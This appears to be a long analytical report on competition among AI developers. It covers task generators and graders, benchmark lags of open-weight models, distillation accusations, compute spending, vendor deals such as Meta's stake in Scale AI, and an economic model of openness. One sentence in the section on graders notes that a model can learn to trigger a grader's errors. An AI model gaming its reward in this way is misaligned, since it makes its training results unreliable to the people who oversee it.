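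*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) applied self-play to software, starting from 101 real issues. One model planted bugs, and a second, the student, tried to repair each one four times. In a preliminary test, all four attempts failed on 47 of 63 tasks and all four succeeded on 3. Only the other 13 tasks (20.6%) gave a mix of successes and failures that the student could learn from. At that rate, a developer would pay for almost five sets of four attempts to get one useful set.

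A stronger model, a newer Qwen of similar size, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. Liang and colleagues trained the student on solutions like these, a form of distillation, then used reinforcement learning on the tasks it now solved only some of the time. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without the stronger model raised the score to 29.1%, a gain not much larger than the variation between test runs.

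### How much a stronger model is worth

These results support part of the case for concentration. Stronger models write more coherent tasks, find more faults in graders and solve tasks that would otherwise provide no training signal. Leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and can use them as generators before anyone else.

Their models also do a growing share of the engineering. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research assignments without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for assignments that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour assignments, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which assignments they give the agents, so the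 increase may not be purely a gain in ability. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Building environments and graders is also software work, but the published figures don't show where in that range it falls.

In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents. Rivals can rent good agents too, so OpenAI's advantage over them is instead the difference between its internal agents and the best ones on sale, plus the difference in cost. The median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, so a rival renting the same amount would pay about $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

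Testing tasks also takes computing power. Under the assumptions of Mechanize's founders described earlier, one long attempt costs $7.50, so eight attempts at each candidate task would cost $60. If one candidate in eight is usable, each usable task would cost $480 to find. Counting only the price of writing a task may therefore overstate how much a generator saves on long tasks. Companies with their own chips pay less for the testing.

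Ivison and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a task generator needs a strong model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks from the strong commercial models, and separately on 3,100 tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had written, audited and repaired itself. They tested the resulting models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

| Source of the training tasks | Easier version | Harder version |
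|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Strong models, before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Strong models, after repair | 65.6% | 29.6% |
| The small model itself | 62.0% | 27.3% |

The small model's own tasks gave about three-quarters of the gain on both tests. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the number of tasks, since the strong models' set had 13,565. Ivison and colleagues suggest that setting a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. If so, a follower with a somewhat weaker generator loses little, at least for tasks like these.

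It is less clear that generated tasks help a model near the frontier. The same 13,565 tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the harder test by 9.1 points, but raised a newer 27-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.3 points. A leader needs harder tasks and has no stronger model to borrow solutions from, while followers have one. This difference should help followers catch up, but it can't put them ahead of the leader.

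### What rivals can rent, copy or download

A follower can generate tasks without renting a leader's model. *Meta-Task* (2026) ran its whole generator on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model. A single environment can also yield many tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments. Building the environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, not counting the tokens used to write and check the tasks.

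Methods also spread quickly. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how another team screened 14,399 Tmax environments and kept about 3,500 that were sound and suitably difficult. Ivison and colleagues say that work inspired their own audit, and the repairs that followed added 5.8 points on the easier test. The Lv and Ivison teams both released their tasks and code. The leaders' internal methods may be better, but a newcomer can start from methods that work.

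Renting a leader's model comes with legal conditions. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms barred them from using its services to train competing models without approval, and Google's terms for the Gemini API also ruled out developing competing models. Generated tasks and graders are model output, so these clauses appear to cover using a leader's model as a task generator for a competing model.

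In practice, the clauses probably constrain some companies much more than others. A large company that depends on a supplier's models would lose a lot if the supplier closed its account. A small or foreign company may take the risk, since a test file carries no obvious sign of which model wrote it. A contract also generally binds only the customer who signed it, not people who later download the data. Anyone can download the Tmax tasks, which a Google model wrote and an OpenAI model repaired. Some open-weight developers impose no such limit. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows users to train other models on its outputs. A cautious rival may therefore be unable to use the best generator but can still use a good one.

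### Where answers are expensive to check

All of these generators depend on checks that are easy to run. Someone who plants a bug already has the correct code, and a program can see whether a file is in the right folder. Even in software, these checks cover only part of what matters. Chen and colleagues' generator discards any bug that the existing tests miss, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that among the many solutions that pass a set of tests, some are better designed than others. Another complained that some developers have a model hastily build a copy of a website that is too buggy to be useful. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that tests are poorly suited to environments that a neural network simulates in images or video.

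Legal advice and business strategy have no working version that a generator can break for a model to restore. A generator can produce a realistic tax problem in seconds, but if it gets the tax rule wrong, its reference answer and rubric will probably contain the same mistake. A second model may not catch the mistake, especially if it was trained on similar data. Someone who knows the rule therefore has to check the task, which brings the cost per task back to what an expert charges.

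Generators should therefore erode a leader's advantage fastest in coding, mathematics and simple computer use. Generating 100,000 tasks at Lv and colleagues' $1 to $8 per task would cost at most $800,000, which almost any serious competitor could pay. In professional work, the advantage stays with whoever can afford expert review or observe how the advice turned out. Leading developers are well placed to do both, but a wealthy rival can hire the same experts, and a law firm or hospital may have better records of outcomes than any AI company.

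## How close do rivals get without the leaders' pipelines?

If the leaders' graders and tasks were decisive, developers without them should fall steadily further behind as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. Developers of open-weight models are the best group for checking this, because nearly all of them trail the leaders and anyone can download and test their models.

Most of these followers have private pipelines of their own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. Comparing the followers with the leaders can therefore show whether a developer needs the leaders' pipelines, but not whether it needs a private pipeline at all.

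### Measuring the gap in months

The usual way to measure how far open models lag is to find the date when a closed model first scored as high as a given open model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applied this method to an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
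| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

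Epoch AI's average lag of four months, for January to May 2026, depends on a generous rule that counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). On those scores it matched closed models that were five to eight months old. But the uncertainty range for its score ran from 148 to 159, wide enough to overlap with much newer models.

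### Is the gap growing?

Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Its estimate has since risen by a month, though the gap in points hardly changed, going from about 7 to 8. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Other measurements suggest that the gap between open and closed models is stable or shrinking. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla found that open models lagged by 4.4 months, but that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and similar projections have not done well. In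 June 2026 Dborin, in *Prediction*, found that the gap was shrinking on Artificial Analysis's main index, and titled his post with a forecast of a frontier open model on 3 December. The average gap he found across 18 benchmarks was flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, the gap was 93 days by Raschka's measure.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic case for followers in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each era. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched that model 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's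 GPT-5.2 after six months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That is roughly right for Kimi but not for GLM, whose six months is only 29% shorter than 8.5 months. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend. The leaders sped up too, from releasing a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era to every 51 days in the agent era. Measured in those release cycles, R1 took about two to catch up, Kimi K2.6 nearly three, and GLM-5.2 between three and four. Followers are matching older models sooner but not clearly getting closer to the leaders' current ones, though individual releases may now bring smaller improvements.

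None of these measurements shows the steadily widening gap that decisive private pipelines would produce.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the leaders on science and math but trailed badly on a programming test that CAISI keeps private (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

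| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Competition math (public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Exploiting known software flaws (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

The first two tests can't show much of a gap because every model scores close to the maximum. The two programming tests are more informative, with GPT-5.5 leading GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public one and 36 on the private one. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily raise a public score by building training environments that resemble the benchmark. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming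 test that CAISI had created.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December. Cloutier and colleagues found the same six-month gap using other benchmarks. However, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, when Epoch AI's average lag for the best open model was four months.

Kimi K3's results were even less consistent. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's index but scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still prefer Fable for their own work. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* summarises a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% at exploiting software flaws, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. It ran code of its choosing on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models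 did so in 20.

If graders that are hard to build explained the leaders' advantage, the longest lags should be in subjects where answers are hard to check. Most of the known long lags are in subjects where checking is easier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model at such tasks, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. CAISI's private programming test is graded automatically with hidden test cases. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a set of questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Leaders may have more or better tasks in these subjects, but the difficulty of grading them can't be the main reason for the lags. Comparable measurements for law, finance or medicine would test the claim more fairly, but few are public.

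All these figures also leave out models that the leaders haven't released. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the company released Fable. On that assumption, an open model that matched Fable 177 days after Fable's release was 291 days behind. The correction should be smaller than 114 days, since followers also spend time testing their models between training and release, but the published gaps are probably still too small.

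### Catching up without copying outputs

Followers save a lot of time just by learning that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, some with much less computing power. DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag in Raschka's table is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

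Followers also build on one another's models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation popular among people who follow Chinese AI, that DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and other companies make up the remaining gap through further training. Cursor similarly built Composer on Kimi K2.5. A company that starts from another's model needs a grading pipeline but can skip much of the most expensive training.

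For that later training, followers can make their own tasks, as DeepSeek and Z.ai have, or buy them from the leaders' vendors. Public collections are now a substantial source too. Nebius's main coding corpus, the SWE-smith tasks and the Tmax terminal tasks total about 95,600, close to the 100,000 assumed in the earlier estimate of entry costs. Many are flawed, and all involve code or the command line, so they don't replace commissioned tasks in medicine or law. The AI start-up Prime Intellect runs a public Environments Hub where developers share environments, and Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests with the company's software. An environment that can score a model in a test can also score it in training, so public test suites add to the supply of graders.

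Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind in coding because public code is plentiful and rewards are easy to verify. Elsewhere he describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up".

The SCALECUA project by Lv and colleagues is one of the better documented examples of training on public tasks. Training cut its small Qwen model's deficit to Claude Opus 4.6 on the OSWorld computer-use test from 30.9 points to 4.0, although the model had practised on the same applications. Epoch AI cites a broader example, Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with the training data and code. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. However, its training included distillation, so it still depended on stronger models.

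Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them that no dataset contains, such as which shortcuts a model is likely to find in an environment. Researchers left Meta to start Mistral, whose Mixtral model was among the strongest open models at the end of 2023, and others have since moved there from OpenAI. But Epoch AI doubts that these moves favour followers overall. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Leaks are harder to assess. The breach at Mercor may have exposed what several developers were trying to teach their models, but there is no public evidence that a rival used the information.

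### The disputes over distillation

Leading developers argue that followers stay close largely by copying. In a memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding, TechInformed reported. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

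Some of this alleged copying targeted the grading pipeline. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made it a reward model for DeepSeek's own training. It also says that distillers use such prompts to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. But the amount of grading seems modest. If all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges were grades, and its model made 64 attempts at each task, the grades would cover about 2,300 tasks. DeepSeek could have used them to train or check a cheaper grader, but there would have been too few to score an entire training run of the usual size.

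The accusations grew over the year. In July the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). In September three American security agencies said in an advisory, reported by CyberScoop, that distillation was the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

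None of the three companies that Anthropic named had replied when TechInformed published its story. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the July accusation by saying that the charges lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of Chinese ability. The interval is weak evidence either way, because successful copying would shorten it too. Independent researchers made a better objection. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several pointed to the lack of evidence and some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations.

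The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. By Raschka's count, Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out on 9 June, while Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run. Fable's outputs could still have contributed to the final stage of training, since Anthropic says another lab, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

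The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model could pick up such answers from chatbot text on the web, so they don't prove deliberate copying. Anthropic's case is stronger because it says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies, its findings support export controls it favours, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. Some large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much of the followers' progress came from it is much less certain.

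### What copying can and can't transfer

Distillation gives a follower examples of what the leader's graders rewarded, but not the graders themselves or the failed attempts and their scores. DeepSeek tested how much the examples alone can do by training several Qwen models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares the results. R1's size here is the number of parameters it uses for each token, which is much smaller than its total.

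| Model | Size | Competition math (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copy reached 91% of R1's math score and 87% of its science score. This was close to a best case for copying, because DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning. Followers who copy closed models often have to reconstruct those models' reasoning, and Anthropic says both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to do this.

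Distillation is also cheap. Epoch AI thinks that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At $15 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the cost of commissioning 100,000 tasks. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power.

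Copying a leader's model has limits. Copies tend to do better on the benchmarks they target than on other work, and a leader can keep its best model private. Epoch AI also doubts that copying alone can teach a model to reason across many environments, since that usually takes large-scale trial and error. If so, a follower would still need its own environments and graders. The self-play experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this view, since their student model gained most from combining a stronger model's solutions with reinforcement learning on its own tasks.

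### Compute and the remaining lag

The record is consistent with the leaders repeatedly gaining a temporary lead. They moved ahead with reasoning models in 2024 and with agents in 2025, and followers matched each advance within months. If the leaders had a more lasting advantage, followers would have taken longer to catch up by late 2026, but Moonshot's most recent lag is among the shortest.

It is much harder to say how much of the remaining lag comes from private pipelines, because followers also have far fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, which considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. That difference alone could easily cause a lag of three to six months. Better graders and more computing power can also partly replace each other, since good graders reduce the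 number of attempts a model needs.

Yet compute doesn't fully explain how close rivals get. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, roughly a ninetieth of its speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi came out six and a half months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index (148.2 against 147.4). Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and can buy from any American data vendor, but its Ergo model was 175 days behind at release. Moonshot, with much less money, was 64 days behind a month earlier. Amazon may have committed only a small part of its resources to Ergo, or Moonshot may have gained from distillation that an American company would avoid for legal reasons. Moonshot may also be better at building environments and graders, which would mean that this know-how matters a great deal but isn't confined to the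 leaders.

The lag may also depend on followers' continued access to the leaders' models. If the leaders block copying or keep their strongest models for internal use, the lag could grow even if nobody's graders change. Epoch AI expects leaders will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which would also increase the lag.

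## How do private pipelines affect competition?

Trailing developers have far fewer chips than the leaders, which alone could explain much of their lag. So private pipelines are one of several causes of concentration, and probably not the largest. They may still matter more than their cost suggests, because a developer with poor graders wastes computing power it has paid for.

### Compute, capital, talent and distribution

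Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a large model into three parts: a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each kind of work, and a low running cost for each use. One model can serve programmers, doctors and tourists, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

High fixed costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose developers together have $100 billion a year left from sales after running costs, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. At most five can break even. If the required spending triples while the total left from sales doubles, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year, but they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

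Graders add little to these fixed costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Payments due in the 12 months after September 2026 come to $69.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on environments, which is 1.4% of that $69.8 billion.

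Much of the know-how for building graders is in people's heads, so an advantage in graders is hard to separate from an advantage in talent. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them away. A lab with more compute can therefore end up with better graders too, because it can more easily hire the people who build them.

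Distribution mainly affects revenue. Google and Microsoft can put their models into office software that people already use, and users are slow to switch. As in search, a company can keep customers this way without having the best product.

### Which expectations came true

In November 2024, competition was fierce, but Korinek and Vipra worried that one or a few firms might later dominate the market, as has happened with many digital platforms. They expected compute to remain a bottleneck, and it has. Anthropic blames its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals.

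The market hasn't tipped to OpenAI, the early leader. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 69% of the generative AI market. Anthropic was so small that Korinek and Vipra's chart grouped it under "Others", but its quarterly revenue has since grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a single year.

Price competition has continued too. Anthropic says price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, 赵 attributes some of the pressure to deep discounts from Meta, Google and Chinese open-weight developers. If that's right, companies without the leaders' pipelines still limit what the leaders can charge. But competition seems less intense than in 2024, when many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, excluding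 stock-based pay and some charitable charges.

Korinek and Vipra also warned of an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model builds the next one faster and pulls away from its competitors. OpenAI's agents complete a growing share of its research tasks, but no developer has pulled away yet.

Their assumption that adapting a model after pre-training was a minor cost has held up poorly. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI then used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. Graders became much more important to OpenAI than the 2024 cost structure implied. But Kourabi and Patel think Google used less than 5% as much compute on later training as on pre-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so heavy reinforcement learning wasn't the only way to compete.

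The concern about "acquisitions-by-proxy" looks well founded. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Nvidia's deal with the AI developer Poolside is about nine times as large. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia is licensing Poolside's model-building software and hiring 109 of its staff, though the parties insist the deal isn't an acquisition.

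### Why a cheap input can still matter

Graders and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on tasks and $10 billion on compute to train on them. If faulty graders waste a fifth of the compute, the developer loses $2 billion, twice the cost of the tasks.

A rival can sometimes make up for weaker graders by buying more chips. In experiments by He and colleagues, detailed scoring had the same benefit as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. If that held at the frontier, which is far from certain, a rival with cruder graders would need to spend $14 billion to $21 billion on computing to match a developer that spent $10 billion and used detailed scoring. But more chips can't fix every fault, because once a model has learned to trigger a grader's errors, further training can make it worse.

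The effect on competition therefore depends on whether rivals can find a substitute for private graders, which can't be judged from the small share of spending that goes to them. But graders also depend on compute, since a start-up with perfect graders and few chips couldn't train a frontier model. Private graders may affect which of the few companies with enough compute leads, but they don't explain why so few companies have enough.

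### Exclusive contracts

Kourabi and Patel report that exclusive contracts are common among environment start-ups. Such a contract could hurt rivals by filling the capacity of a good but small supplier, or by reserving something rivals can't easily copy, such as environments built on a private codebase.

How much exclusive contracts harm competition depends on the share of suppliers they tie up. By Kourabi and Patel's counts, Anthropic works with roughly a third of environment companies. Even if all those contracts were exclusive, about two-thirds of the companies would remain available, except for any that had signed exclusively with another developer. The larger data vendors also sell to several developers. However, the best suppliers could all be in Anthropic's third.

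The effect on competition also depends on the contract terms. Exclusive rights to a set of tasks usually sell for four to five times the normal price, but the vendor may still write similar tasks for other developers. If a vendor agrees to work for only one developer, the others can't hire it at all. It isn't clear how common each arrangement is, so the idea that these contracts keep capable rivals from the frontier remains conjecture.

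### Meta and Scale AI

A developer that buys a stake in a supplier could stop it from serving rivals or use rivals' orders to learn their plans. The best documented purchase of this kind was in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to do less business with Scale. According to heise online's *After Meta entry*, Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale that year. That is about 14% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

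OpenAI's departure from Scale is weaker evidence. A spokesperson said OpenAI had already been winding down its work with Scale, which supplied a small fraction of its data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). OpenAI wanted more specialised expertise and had turned to newer suppliers such as Mercor.

The size of Meta's stake in Scale seems to have mattered to rivals. Korinek and Vipra (2024) already listed Meta, Amazon and Nvidia among Scale's investors, and Google and OpenAI were customers anyway. Rivals evidently found it harder to accept a 49% stake combined with the loss of Scale's chief executive. Meta's shares carry no votes, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), but Wang is both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. Smaller investments remain common. Stanciuc reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief,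 took part in the latest funding round for the environment maker Plato.

Scale has since turned toward other customers. It hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO, which Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reads as a shift to selling AI to large organisations. In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves frontier developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so the two companies may not have left completely, or may have come back.

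After Meta's deal with Scale, rival laboratories chose to leave Scale and other vendors took over the work, so this wasn't foreclosure in the usual sense. The deal mainly hurt Scale's business with the laboratories. Meta's rivals had to move their projects and lost a neutral supplier, but it is conjecture that this slowed their models or that Meta learned anything useful from their past orders. A similar deal would do more damage if only two or three good vendors were left.

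### Software companies that favour one developer

A software company can help one AI developer build training environments around its product and refuse to help the others. Partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling are public, but outsiders can only guess how they affect training. A refusal also matters less if a rival developer can pay about $300,000 for a copy of even a complex product like Slack.

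A company can do more harm by keeping a rival's finished agent out of the real product. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Even an agent trained on a perfect copy of Amazon can't shop there if Amazon blocks it. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that OpenAI was negotiating for access, which might depend on OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud and chips. They also expect Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict outside agents as far as competition law allows. These companies have an obvious motive, since outside agents compete with their own assistants and let shoppers skip advertisements.

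Developers can also favour some companies over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put them ahead of their competitors.

### Competing with customers

An application company that sends its users' requests to a developer's model reveals which tasks people pay for and where the model fails. The developer could turn those requests into training tasks and then sell a competing product.

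Cursor's relationships with frontier developers involve a conflict of interest. It built its coding tool partly on models from companies that sell their own coding agents, and it now belongs to SpaceX, another frontier developer. OpenAI reversed a decision to cut off Cursor's access to its models, which shows how much such a company can depend on its competitors. Cursor's staff also investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training.

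This does not establish that a developer has used customers' requests to compete with them. Customers would find such use hard to detect, because a developer could get the same product ideas from market research or public complaints.

### What private ownership makes possible

Developers may spend less on graders if rivals can copy them immediately, but they probably don't need permanent secrecy. If about 15% of tasks expire each quarter, as roughly guessed earlier, about half are obsolete after a year and nearly three-quarters after two. A developer that kept its tasks private for two years would therefore get most of their value. Some good graders are also built without this protection. Lv et al. and Ivison et al. released theirs, although research groups have other reasons to build graders.

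Specialist suppliers can spread the cost of a task over several buyers. If five developers each commissioned their own version of 10,000 tasks at $2,000 per task, they would pay $100 million in total. A vendor could make one set for $20 million and sell it to all five. Vendors also carry know-how from one customer to the next, which most helps developers that are behind. These benefits could shrink if developers do more of the work themselves, because they would share less with the rest of the market. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" lately.

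Private data also help companies outside the frontier, as Cursor and Windsurf showed in coding. Korinek and Vipra point out that a hospital or manufacturer usually already has the records it needs to adapt a model to its own work. Owners of unusual data can also refuse to sell to a leading developer. According to Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, the start-up General Intuition turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its video game recordings and was later raising money at a $2 billion valuation.

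SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows that this kind of entry can be short-lived. The purchase made an independent competitor part of a frontier developer, although the $60 billion price may encourage other founders to enter the same way.

### When a developer gains from opening up

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-period model to explain when developers profit from giving away valuable technology. A developer sells access to its model to an application company, and a rival developer arrives in the second period. Releasing weights, documentation or tools makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the company uses it more. But some of what the developer releases also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later.

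Experience works in the developer's favour. The more the customer uses the first model, the better it gets at adapting that model, and in the basic version none of this skill carries over to the rival's. At equal prices, the customer stays if:

k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

Here k measures how much the customer learns from use. The developer can charge a high fee or a low one, and it chooses the fee and openness together. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Their formulas give these results:

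| k | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Customer's later choice | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Stays | 9.49 |

When the customer learns little, keeping it would cost the developer too much, so the developer opens its technology fully and earns what it can now. When the customer learns a moderate amount, it is worth keeping, and the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. When the customer learns a lot, a low fee encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the technology is almost fully open.

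Forcing the developer to open up completely can therefore reduce total welfare. At a k of 0.26, the developer would lose the customer later anyway, so it would charge the high fee from the start. First-period use would fall to 3.13, and total welfare would fall by about 3%. But the result is fragile. At a k of 0.25, the same rule raises welfare by about 6%, and the harm can disappear if the customer's experience also helps the customer use the rival's model.

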